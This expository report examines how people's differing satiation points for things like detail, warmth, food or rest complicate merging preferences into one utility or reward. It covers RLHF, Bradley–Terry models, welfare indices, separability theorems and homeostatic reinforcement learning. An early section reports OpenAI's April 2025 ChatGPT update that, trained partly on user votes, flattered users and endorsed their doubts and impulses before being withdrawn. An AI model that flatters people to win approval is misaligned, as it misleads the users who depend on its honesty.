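# Combining human preferences into one utility when people reach "enough" at different points

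## The question, the terms and a small example

Satiation is the point at which more of a good thing stops making a person better off. People reach it at different amounts, and the same person may have enough rest long before she has enough income. One reader of an answer about a tax form has enough detail after a paragraph, while another wants three pages. These differences cause no trouble while each person chooses for herself, but they become a problem when somebody has to score options for many people with a single number. Companies that train AI chatbots routinely do this. They collect judgements from both kinds of reader, and the system that learns from them must give each answer one score.

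Readers often disagree about length. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two collections of human judgements on chatbot answers in which several people had judged the same pair. Leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, they found that people preferred opposite answers in about 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Differences in how much detail, explanation or illustration people wanted played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 44% of the sampled HelpSteer2 cases, more than any other cause. These figures are consistent with readers having different satiation points, but they don't prove it, since a person who picks the shorter answer may have had enough detail or may have found the longer one badly written.

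### Utility, reward, components and groups

In this report, utility is a number assigned to each option, with higher numbers for options that are better for a given person or group. Reward is the number that a learning system is trained to increase. Designers hope that the two will rise together.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. The model writes answers, reward signals from several sources rate them, and an update makes higher-rated answers more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, and that user votes, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift.

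A component is a separately measurable part of well-being, such as income or rest, or of an answer's quality, such as detail or warmth. Measuring one requires deciding what to count. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human judgements on chatbot answers, people rate verbosity on its own scale, relative to the length they would expect from the prompt. A long answer counts as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from useful detail. Finding the point where readers have enough detail would require separating the two, because a reader can tire of repetition well before she has learned all she wants to know.

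A group is a set of people who share a utility function, including its satiation points. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses "user types" for nearly the same thing, because nobody has enough data to learn a separate function for every individual. Groups don't have to match age, nationality or income. Two neighbours with the same job can belong to different groups if only one of them likes long answers.

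### Three shapes a curve can take

"Enough" covers several patterns that lead to different advice. In what follows, x is the amount of a component, s is the satiation point and u(x) is the utility the component brings.

With diminishing returns, each further unit adds less than the one before. A standard formula is

u(x) = ln(1 + x).

The gain shrinks but never reaches zero, so strictly speaking this curve has no satiation point at all. With a plateau, utility rises up to s and then stays flat:

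u(x) = min(x, s).

Extra amounts are neither good nor bad. With an ideal point, extra amounts do harm, so utility peaks at s and falls on either side:

u(x) = −(x − s)².

One of the user types that Shirali and colleagues invent for a summarisation task has an ideal point. Users of this type value a medium-length summary at 1 and both the short and the long summary at 0.

The shapes matter most to whoever decides how much to supply. Under diminishing returns, they always have some reason to add more, though the effort may do more good elsewhere. On a plateau, they have no reason to add or cut. Past an ideal point, they have a reason to cut. Judgements about amounts below s do little to distinguish a plateau from an ideal point, because both curves are still rising there, so only people who have seen more than they want can show which one applies.

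### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard way of turning human judgements into a reward. People compare outputs and pick the one they prefer. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns to give higher scores to the outputs that people pick. Training then adjusts the AI model to produce outputs that score well.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to large neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors chose between pairs of clips one or two seconds long. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked outputs, and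 the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the language model to score highly on it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

The step from choices to scores needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their utilities:

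P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

If x has utility 2 and y has utility 1, the difference is 1 and a person picks x about 73% of the time. Equal utilities give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting a reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

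The formula uses only the difference between the two utilities, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability at 73%. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But they carry more information than a ranking. Utilities of 2 and 1 rank two options in the same order as utilities of 20 and 1, but Bradley–Terry predicts a near-certain choice only for the second pair.

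The three curves therefore lead to different choices. Suppose a reader's satiation point for detail, if she has one, is 1 unit, and she compares two answers that differ only in detail, one with 3 units and the other with 2. With diminishing returns, she picks the more detailed answer about 57% of the time. On a plateau, the two answers have equal utility and she picks each half the time. With an ideal point, the utilities are −4 for 3 units and −1 for 2, and she picks the more detailed answer about 5% of the time. Some data collection methods let people report a tie directly. Christiano and colleagues, for example, let people mark two clips as equally good and recorded the judgement as half a vote for each.

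For one person, the randomness in the formula represents mistakes and indecision. When a developer fits a single Bradley–Terry model to many people, that randomness also has to account for the differences between them. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes the standard procedure as treating variation between users as noise around a shared ranking. Zhang and colleagues provide evidence against that interpretation, tracing most of the disagreements they examined to individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

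### What "one utility" can mean

People who ask whether one utility function can cover all this may be asking whether such a function exists for a person, whether somebody has chosen one to represent several groups, or whether pooled feedback can reveal one. Evidence that one of these is true often doesn't support the others.

Existence means that some function ranks every option as a single person would. Satiation doesn't rule this out, because a curve that goes flat or turns down is still a function. But if she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no such function exists, because no three numbers can reproduce her choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons, which could easily happen when answers vary in both detail and warmth.

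A more basic doubt is whether the recorded judgements express preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many do not, because people make up an answer on the spot or read the same question differently. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They worry most about judgements about values. A taste for short answers may well be steadier, though their result does not establish that.

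Whoever chooses a function for several groups is responsible for that choice. The obvious candidate is average utility, the mean of people's utilities for an option on a scale assumed to be comparable between them. Shirali and colleagues favour it and give a formal argument for restricting the choice to weighted sums of the groups' utilities. But they also call the choice "inherently a social and policy question" and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. A function of this kind can always be written down once the groups' utilities are known, but people dispute whether it is the right one.

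Recovery is a question about data. Pooled feedback is a set of judgements from many people, combined without a record of who gave which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the missing identities as "hidden context", which is information that affects the judgements but that the reward model never receives.

Pooled judgements can fail to show which of two answers has the higher average utility. Suppose 55% of them favour a long answer over a short one. Every reader could like the long answer slightly better, by 0.2 units of utility. Alternatively, three-quarters of readers could like it better by 1 unit, while the remaining quarter, who had enough long before the end, like the short answer better by 5. Under Bradley–Terry, both populations produce the same 55%, but average utility favours the long answer by 0.2 units in the first and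 the short answer by 0.5 units in the second. Collecting more judgements of the same pair would only make the estimate of 55% more precise. This problem can arise even if every reader has a valid utility function and everyone agrees that the average is the right target.

### Three answers and three groups

A constructed example with two components, detail and warmth, lets us work through these questions with numbers. Real users do seem to want different amounts of warmth. Fortune (2026) reported that some ChatGPT users were still attached to an older model, GPT-4o, and that OpenAI had taken feedback about its "conversational style and warmth" into account in later models. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that OpenAI added a setting for more or less warmth in December 2025. The company had already conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that,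 with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

Suppose that a system can give one of three answers to the same question. Answer X has 3 units of detail and no warmth. Answer Y has 1 unit of each. Answer Z has no detail and 3 units of warmth. Every group values a unit of detail at 1 and a unit of warmth at 1.1 until it has enough, and after that further units add nothing. All satiation in the example is thus of the plateau kind. For an answer with detail d and warmth w, a group's utility is

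u(d, w) = min(d, s_d) + 1.1 × min(w, s_w),

where s_d and s_w are the group's satiation points for detail and warmth. A group that never has enough of a component has no cap on it, and the full amount counts.

Group 1 satiates in warmth at 1 unit but does not satiate in detail. Group 2 satiates in both at 1 unit, and group 3 satiates in neither. Answer Z is worth only 1.1 to group 1, because the second and third units of warmth add nothing. All three units count for group 3, so Z is worth 3.3. The full set of utilities follows.

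| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Z | 0 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

The groups agree on what each unit is worth before satiation, so every difference between their columns comes from the satiation points. Warmth is worth 1.1 rather than 1 to avoid ties, because at 1, groups 2 and 3 would both be indifferent between X and Z. The example also puts all three groups on one scale, so a gain of 1 means as much to a member of one group as to a member of any other. Choices alone could not establish that the groups share a scale, but any ranking of the three answers by average utility depends on it.

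## Modelling well-being as one total or as separate components

Two of the three groups in the table stop gaining from warmth, and one of those two also stops gaining from detail, yet each group still has a single utility for every answer. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that such a utility exists under fairly weak conditions. He considered a person who ranks bundles, which are lists of amounts, such as hours of rest and units of income. Her preferences are complete if she can compare any two bundles. They are transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. They are continuous if a strict preference between two bundles survives any small enough change in them. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) gives a version of the theorem in which complete and transitive preferences have a continuous utility function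 exactly when the preferences are continuous.

None of these conditions requires that more be better, so they allow satiation. They also allow interdependence, where the value of one component depends on the level of another, as the value of food depends on having water.

### Preferences that no single number fits

Lexical priority rules out a utility function when health varies continuously. Suppose a woman ranks her prospects by health and looks at income only when health is equal. At any health level she prefers an income of 1 to an income of 0, so a utility function would have to leave a gap between the utilities of the two. She prefers any improvement in health to any gain in income, so the gaps for different health levels cannot overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, and each health level must have a different one. But a continuous range of health has more levels than there are fractions,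 so no such function can exist. *Homotheticity and Separability*, a chapter of a microeconomics text, also uses lexical preferences as its example of an ordering without a utility function.

The argument depends on health varying continuously. If a doctor records health in whole points from 0 to 10, and income is always below 1,000 units, the formula 1,000 × health + income reproduces the woman's ranking. A designer who works with rating scales can therefore imitate lexical priority with a large enough weight. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas allows that a rule such as not killing people might deserve lexical priority, but warns that a system could then accept extreme losses in everything ranked below it.

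Incomplete preferences are the other obstacle. Suppose a reader who never has enough of either component can say only that a unit of warmth is worth between 0.8 and 1.1 units of detail to her. Answer X is worth 3 units of detail and answer Y between 1.8 and 2.1, so she prefers X. Answer Z is worth between 2.4 and 3.3, so she cannot rank it against X. Giving X and Z the same number doesn't solve this, because a slightly better X, with 3.1 units of detail, would need a higher number and would then rank above Z, although she cannot rank that pair either.

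A set of utility functions can represent her preferences, one for each exchange rate between 0.8 and 1.1. She prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (2018) describes a general result of this kind. It also argues that when options vary without gaps, continuity in the sense of Debreu's theorem implies completeness, so any theory of incomplete preferences has to weaken continuity. A developer who needs one score for this reader must pick a function from the set, and her preferences don't determine which one.

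### Models with one total

Even when a utility function exists, somebody has to write down a formula for it. The simplest is a weighted sum,

T = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is the amount of a component and each w is its weight. An aggregate welfare model treats every gain in T alike, whichever component it comes from and however much of that component the person already has. Bending the total afterwards, for example by using ln(1 + T), does not change how the model ranks options for one person, because a larger T still gets a larger number. The bend matters only when someone averages over several people or weighs up risks.

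Another way to get a total is to ask people in surveys to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Each respondent combines the components herself, so her answer already reflects her satiation points and any interdependence between components. However, her score does not show which component she lacks. Analysts then often treat all steps on the scale as equal. Under the UK Treasury's guidance on wellbeing appraisal, a one-point rise that lasts a year counts as one unit whether the person goes from 3 to 4 or from 8 to 9.

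The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes, is a mixed case. It combines life expectancy, education and national income per head into one total, but gives each its own scale first. The income component is

I = ln(income / 100) / ln(75,000 / 100),

with income in dollars adjusted for purchasing power and a cap of 1 on the result. Each doubling of income adds about 0.105, and income above $75,000 adds nothing. In the terms used here, income has diminishing returns up to a plateau. Life expectancy rises in a straight line from 0 at 20 years to 1 at 85 years, where it too has a cap.

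Until 2010 the programme took the arithmetic mean of the three components. Since then it has used the geometric mean, the cube root of their product. That change can reverse a ranking, as it does for these two invented countries:

| Country | Life expectancy | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

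A ranks higher under the arithmetic mean because its good health and schooling make up for its poverty. B ranks higher under the geometric mean, which responds to percentage changes. A's income score is a third of its health score, so a small gain in income would raise A's geometric mean three times as much as an equal gain in health.

A formula that penalises imbalance makes the scarce component more valuable relative to the others. A's income score corresponds to about $730 a head. Under the arithmetic mean, A could lose about $74 of that for an extra year of life expectancy and keep the same index value, but under the geometric mean it could lose only about $25. The economist Martin Ravallion criticised the 2010 index for putting such a low value on longer lives in poor countries.

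### Models with a curve for each component

A component-specific satiation model builds "enough" into each component before combining them. The example with three groups uses a capped sum, which for any number of components is

U = w₁ min(x₁, s₁) + w₂ min(x₂, s₂) + … + wₙ min(xₙ, sₙ).

With ideal points in place of plateaus, the usual formula is quadratic:

U = −w₁(x₁ − s₁)² − w₂(x₂ − s₂)² − … − wₙ(xₙ − sₙ)².

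Pihlakas proposes the quadratic form for AI systems. He borrows the idea from homeostasis, the way an organism keeps its temperature or water level within a healthy range. With equal weights, missing one target by 3 units costs 9, while missing three targets by 1 unit each costs only 3, so a system that maximises U attends first to the worst shortfall. He separates objectives with a target range, which have an ideal point, from objectives such as money, which have diminishing returns. (He also notes that some needs, such as novelty, come back the next day, which a fixed formula leaves out.)

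Combining both curves in one formula requires care with units. If money enters as a natural logarithm with a weight of 1 and the penalty for missing a target is the squared deviation, making up for a deviation of 3 units requires multiplying the money by about 8,100. The target would then outweigh almost any financial consideration. That may be right for body temperature, but it is hard to defend for the length of an answer.

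Sabina Alkire and James Foster's method of measuring poverty also gives each component a cutoff. A person is deprived in schooling, for instance, if she has had fewer years of it than the cutoff. She counts as poor if the weighted share of components in which she is deprived reaches a second cutoff. The United Nations' global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses this method with ten indicators and a second cutoff of one-third. Schooling above the cutoff cannot offset a lack of clean water.

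In the simplest version of the method, only crossing a cutoff counts. If the schooling cutoff is six years, going from four years to five changes nothing. Another version measures a poor person's shortfall as a share of the cutoff. That share is 1 − min(x, s)/s, where x is the person's level and s is the cutoff, so this version is a capped sum reversed so that higher values mean greater poverty. The cutoffs are judgements about a decent minimum. A woman with seven years of schooling may well gain from an eighth, but the measure ignores that gain because its purpose is to track poverty.

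Satiation can also be estimated from what people do. The transport researcher Chandra Bhat developed a model for choices in which people take some of several things at once, such as leisure activities over a weekend. In Bhat's *The Multiple Discrete-Continuous Extreme Value (MDCEV) Model* (2008), utility is

U = Σ (γₖ/αₖ) ψₖ [(xₖ/γₖ + 1)^αₖ − 1],

where xₖ is the amount of good k. The parameter ψₖ is the value of the very first bit of the good. The satiation parameter αₖ governs how fast that value falls. At αₖ = 1 it does not fall at all, and the lower αₖ gets, the faster it falls. The parameter γₖ lets a person take none of a good, and it also affects how quickly satiation sets in. Although Bhat calls this satiation, in the terms used here it is diminishing returns.

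People's allocations reveal these parameters because a person who divides her time sensibly gets about the same benefit from the last minute of each activity she does. Suppose her utility is 2 ln(1 + rest) + ln(1 + company), which is Bhat's formula with both γ's at 1 and both α's approaching 0. With one free hour she only rests, but with ten she rests for seven and spends three in company. Without satiation she would rest for all ten, so her satiation can be inferred from the split and how it changes with the time available. *A New Flexible Multiple Discrete-Continuous Extreme Value*, a later paper on the same family of models, notes that Bhat's model reduces to the standard multinomial logit when everyone chooses only one option. The Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case of that logit. Picking one of two chatbot answers therefore reveals much less about a person's satiation than deciding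 how much of each component to have.

### When the components interact

All the formulas in the last few paragraphs except the poverty count are sums with one term per component. This property, called additive separability, is a stronger assumption than it looks. *Homotheticity and Separability* gives a test for smooth functions: the benefit of a little more of one component must not change with the amount of any other.

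The test can give different results for two utility functions that express the same preferences. With the utility (1 + d)(1 + w) for detail d and warmth w, a first unit of warmth adds 1 when there is no detail and 2 when there is one unit of detail, so the components seem to interact. The logarithm of this utility, ln(1 + d) + ln(1 + w), ranks every answer identically but is a sum. The same is true of the geometric mean in the Human Development Index, whose logarithm is the average of three logarithms. The rankings produced by both versions of the index are therefore additively separable.

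Utility from food and water cannot always be written as a food term plus a water term, even after rescaling. Suppose a hiker needs a unit of water to benefit from each unit of food, so her utility is min(food, water). Starting from one unit of each, she gains nothing from extra food alone or extra water alone. If her utility were a sum, neither term would rise between one unit and two, so two units of each would be no better than one. But she prefers two of each. The argument uses only her ranking of these options, so it holds however her utility is rescaled.

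Her satiation point for food also depends on how much water she has. With one unit of water, she has enough food at one unit, and with two units of water, she has enough at two. An additively separable model cannot reproduce this, because its food curve levels off or peaks at the same amount of food regardless of water. Pihlakas observes that eating twice the normal amount does not make up for having nothing to drink. His quadratic formula is consistent with this, because it treats food beyond the target as harmful. But it still gives the next glass of water the same value for a starving person as for a well-fed one.

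*Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1960) shows when a person's well-being can be modelled as a sum of components. An additive utility function exists if her preferences are continuous, at least three components matter to her, and her ranking of combinations of any subset of components does not depend on the fixed levels of the rest. Root and Sadler (2026), who build on this result to study strategic interactions in *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, point out that the function is unique except for its zero point and unit. It is therefore meaningful to say that one person gains twice as much from rest as from income, but the result does not put different people's gains on a common scale.

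Even if a person's ranking of amounts of each component never depends on the other components, her well-being may not be a sum of separate components. *Homotheticity and Separability* gives the example (x₁ + x₂)(x₂ + x₃), where more of each component is always better, whatever the amounts of the others. The rate at which the person would trade the first component for the second depends on how much she has of the third, so no rescaling turns the formula into a sum with one term for each component.

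W. M. Gorman studied the question in *Conditions for Additive Separability* (1968). His theorem on overlapping groups of components reduces the number of conditions to test. Suppose a person's trade-offs between income and rest don't depend on her health, and her trade-offs between rest and health don't depend on her income. Then her trade-offs between income and health don't depend on her rest, so that condition needs no separate test.

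This shortcut can fail when preferences plateau. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which Gorman's theorem fails because the groups are only nonstrictly separable. Roughly, this means that changes in other components can turn a preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. For example, the hiker's preference for more food becomes a tie when she runs short of water. An analyst who expects such plateaus should test every combination directly.

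With only two components, as in the three-answer example, Debreu's condition is too weak, because anyone who always wants more of both meets it. The chapter on separability adds that, for smooth utilities that increase in both components, the rate at which a person would trade detail for warmth must be the product of a factor that depends only on detail and one that depends only on warmth. Debreu's proof relies on a geometrical result about three families of parallel lines. The idea is that one must be able to stretch the detail axis and the warmth axis until the curves joining equally good answers all become parallel straight lines. No stretching can do this to the hiker's curves, because they have right-angled corners.

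### The three answers under each model

The plain total, detail + 1.1 × warmth, is 3.3 for Z, 3 for X and 2.1 for Y. Only group 3, which never has enough of either component, ranks the answers in that order. Group 1 ranks them X, Y, Z and group 2 ranks them Y, Z, X, so the total orders only one of the three pairs correctly for each of these groups. A system that always chose the answer with the highest total would give group 1 its worst answer, with a utility of 1.1 instead of the 3 it would get from X. Group 2 would also get 1.1, instead of 2.1 from Y.

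Setting the weight on warmth to 0.3 puts X, Y and Z in the order group 1 wants, with totals of 3, 1.3 and 0.9. But this weight misranks some short answers. Group 1 prefers an answer with only one unit of warmth to one with only one unit of detail, by 1.1 to 1, yet the total is higher for the detail, by 1 to 0.3. The low weight offsets the second and third units of warmth, which group 1 doesn't want, but it also undervalues the first.

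No positive weights work for group 2, because Y beats X only if the weight on warmth is more than twice the weight on detail, and Y beats Z only if the weight on detail is more than twice the weight on warmth. Negative weights can work. Weights of −1 on detail and −0.9 on warmth put the answers in the order Y, Z, X, but they also make an answer with no detail and no warmth the best of all.

The capped sum gets all nine utilities right, but only because the example assumes that people's utilities are capped sums. It too would fail for a hiker choosing rations. More generally, a capped sum with very high caps is a plain total, so with unlimited data the capped sum can never fit worse than the plain total. The plain total is still the better choice when people stay below their satiation points. If no answer had more than 1 unit of detail or warmth, the plain total would be right for all three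 groups, and estimating caps would only add error.

### What the extra parameters need

An analyst needs nine numbers to rank options by a weighted sum of ten components, because only the ratios between the weights matter. Capping each component at a satiation point adds ten numbers, for a total of 19. Including an interaction term for each pair of components would add 45 more. If groups have different satiation points, each group needs its own set.

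An analyst cannot estimate a satiation point higher than any amount people have seen. If the most detailed answer in a dataset has 3 units of detail, satiation points of 4 and 40 predict the same choices. A satiation point well within the observed range can also be hard to locate. Suppose an analyst knows that group 1 values warmth at 1.1 a unit and never has enough detail, and then learns that the group ranks the answers in the order X, Y, Z. Any satiation point for warmth below about 1.9 units produces that order. How often people choose each answer narrows the possible satiation points, provided that the Bradley–Terry formula describes their choices correctly. Answers with intermediate amounts of warmth would be more informative.

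In Bhat's model, lowering α and lowering γ both make the value of each additional unit of a good fall faster, so researchers can rarely distinguish the two effects using observed allocations. Bhat recommends fixing one parameter and estimating the other. His standard model also adds utility across goods, so it cannot represent food and water being worth more together than separately. In 2015, Bhat, Castro and Pinjari published a version with interaction terms, which requires even more data.

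Testing whether a sum is appropriate can be laborious. Root and Sadler show that, in the games they study, four well-chosen comparisons are enough to reveal preferences that no sum fits, provided the options vary richly enough. With a finite list of options, such as ratings on a five-point scale, an analyst may have to check arbitrarily long sequences of comparisons.

A more common problem is that when components rise and fall together, an analyst can't tell which one people have had enough of. Suppose every answer in a dataset has as much warmth as detail, and readers' utility climbs by 2.1 for each unit of both up to 1 unit, then by 1 per unit after that. Warmth may add 1.1 per unit until readers have enough of it at 1 unit, while detail keeps adding 1 per unit. It may also be the other way round. Both accounts fit every comparison equally well, and the analyst can only decide between them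 by showing people answers that have much more of one component than the other.

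## Whether one reward signal can track needs that fill up over time

The formulas in the last section score a finished bundle of components. But people use up food and rest and have to replace them, so the value of another unit depends on when it arrives. Reinforcement learning deals with choices made over time. At each step, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes its total reward. The total usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

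Suppose a designer gives a feeding agent a reward of 1 per meal. The tenth meal in a row earns the same reward as the first, so the agent does best by eating constantly. Lowering the reward to 0.1 makes food less attractive at every level of hunger, including starvation. No fixed reward works, because the value of a meal falls from high to zero as the agent fills up.

### Reward as a fall in drive

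Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, calculate the reward from the agent's internal condition. Their agent has internal levels h₁, h₂ and so on, such as blood sugar and body temperature. Each level has a set point h*, which is an ideal point in the terms used here. The drive measures how far the levels are from their set points:

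D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m).

The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it causes, so an action that increases the drive has a negative reward.

In an example with n = 4 and m = 2, an agent needs food and water. A meal supplies 2 units of food, and a drink supplies 2 units of water.

| Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive | Reward for a meal | Reward for a drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
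| 4 | 2 | 16.5 | 10.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 2 | 4.0 | −1.7 | 4.0 |

The same meal gives a reward of 10.8 to a very hungry agent and −1.7 to one that has had enough. The reward for a drink rises from 0.5 to 4 down the table, although the agent is equally thirsty throughout, because severe hunger reduces the reward for relieving thirst. Keramati and Gutkin intended this effect, which appears whenever n > m > 1. They cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

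Squaring the drive in this example gives a sum with one term per need, so the ranking of internal states is additively separable. The needs affect each other only through the sizes of the gains, which matter because the agent adds up rewards over time. Thirst makes food less valuable, as it does for the hiker in the last section, but never worthless.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent with this reward keeps its levels close to their set points. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂, D₃ for the drive after each step. The discounted total of the rewards is

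(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the policy with the highest total reward is the one with the lowest discounted total of drives.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent in the first row eats twice and then drinks. Its drive falls to 5.7, then 4, then 0, for a discounted total of 9.3, and its total reward is 15.6. If it drinks first and then eats twice, its drive falls to 16, then 4, then 0, for a discounted total of 19.6, and its total reward is 14.5.

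Without discounting, both orders give a total reward of 16.5, which is the starting drive minus the final drive. A week's fast followed by two meals and a drink would give the same total. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an agent has to discount future rewards to keep its body stable, and suggest that this is a reason animals do so. Their conclusion depends on rewarding changes in drive. If a designer instead penalised the agent at every step by its current drive, the week's fast would reduce the total reward with or without discounting.

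The proof covers paths that end at the set points. If an episode stops before reaching them, the final drive is not multiplied by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, this gives it ten times the weight it would otherwise have, so an agent may tolerate shortages for longer if it can relieve them just before the end.

### Why the agent has to observe its own levels

The state from which the agent learns has to include its internal levels. An agent that observed only its kitchen would find that the same meal sometimes gave a reward of 10.8, sometimes 1.7 and sometimes −1.7. If the three cases were equally common, it would learn to expect about 3.6 from a meal and would keep eating when full. But including the levels multiplies the number of states by 10,000 if there are four needs with ten possible levels each.

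An agent that knows its levels can also learn to act before a need arises. Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern in simulation. Warming up early moves the agent away from its set point for a while, but it reduces the discounted total of deviations over the day. A rule that corrects each deficit only after it appears would not produce this early warming.

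Animals have to estimate what a meal will do for them before they have digested it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals base this estimate on taste. That would explain why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes nourishing but has no nutritional value.

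One model of very palatable food adds a fixed bonus T to the fall in drive. When the drive is the squared deviation from the set point, adding T to a portion of size K has the same effect on behaviour as raising the set point by T/(2K). For example, a bonus of 4 on portions of 2 units raises the effective set point by 1 unit. A designer who rewarded an agent separately for each portion, perhaps to encourage it to eat at all, would raise the agent's effective set point in the same way.

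Later work has applied the framework to particular nutrients. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* starts from the idea that a nutrient's power to reinforce behaviour should depend on current appetite, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the approach to diets. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory does not yet cover rewards without a known regulatory system, such as social rewards and novelty. Warmth in a chatbot's answers is probably another such reward, since nobody has identified an internal level that it replenishes.

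### Objectives that a reward without memory cannot express

Keramati and Gutkin's reward is Markovian once the state includes the levels, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask which objectives a single reward of this kind can express. They consider an agent with several reward functions. Each function gives a policy an expected discounted total, and an objective is any rule that ranks policies by these totals. Their main theorem is that if a single Markovian reward reproduces the ranking, a weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

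One objective they rule out is meeting as many thresholds as possible. Suppose an agent chooses once between a road that leads to 10 units of food and a road that leads to 10 units of water, and the threshold for each is 4. Either road meets one threshold. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin expects 5 units of each, which meets both, so tossing the coin ranks highest under this objective. But under any reward for states and actions, the coin-tosser's expected total is halfway between the totals for the two roads, so it cannot exceed both. A reward can express the objective only if, for each threshold, either every policy reaches it or none does.

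Similar results hold for lexical priority, for maximising the worst-performing component, and for maximising one component subject to a minimum for another. Each has exceptions in which only one of the rewards matters. Skalse and Abate also prove that a Markovian reward cannot express a curved function of the total reward, such as the logarithm in the last section. A designer who prefers a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing therefore cannot express that preference by adjusting the reward at each step.

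These proofs require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If a designer only needs one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy picks one fixed action in each state, some Markovian reward will always make it optimal. Skalse and Abate consider this test too weak because learning algorithms in complex settings rarely find the best policy. A reward that misranks the other policies can then steer the agent to a bad one.

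The proofs also keep the states fixed and apply the thresholds to expected totals. The coin-tosser expects 5 units of food and 5 of water, but always ends up with 10 of one and none of the other, which hardly meets both needs. If the state includes a record of the food and water collected so far, the designer can give a reward of 1 the first time the record passes each threshold. Without discounting, the total reward is the number of needs the agent actually meets. This ranking differs from the one Skalse and Abate show to be impossible, and it seems better for satiable needs. Homeostatic reinforcement learning works for the same reason, since it applies the curve to actual levels and the state contains those levels.

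### Needs with different time horizons

The levels of the needs may not be enough when their value fades with delay at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 on the day and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00 and playing forever 1.00. Playing for one day and then working forever is worth 3.20, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18. The agent's best plan is therefore to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice, so it puts off work again and ends up playing forever, the worst of the four options.

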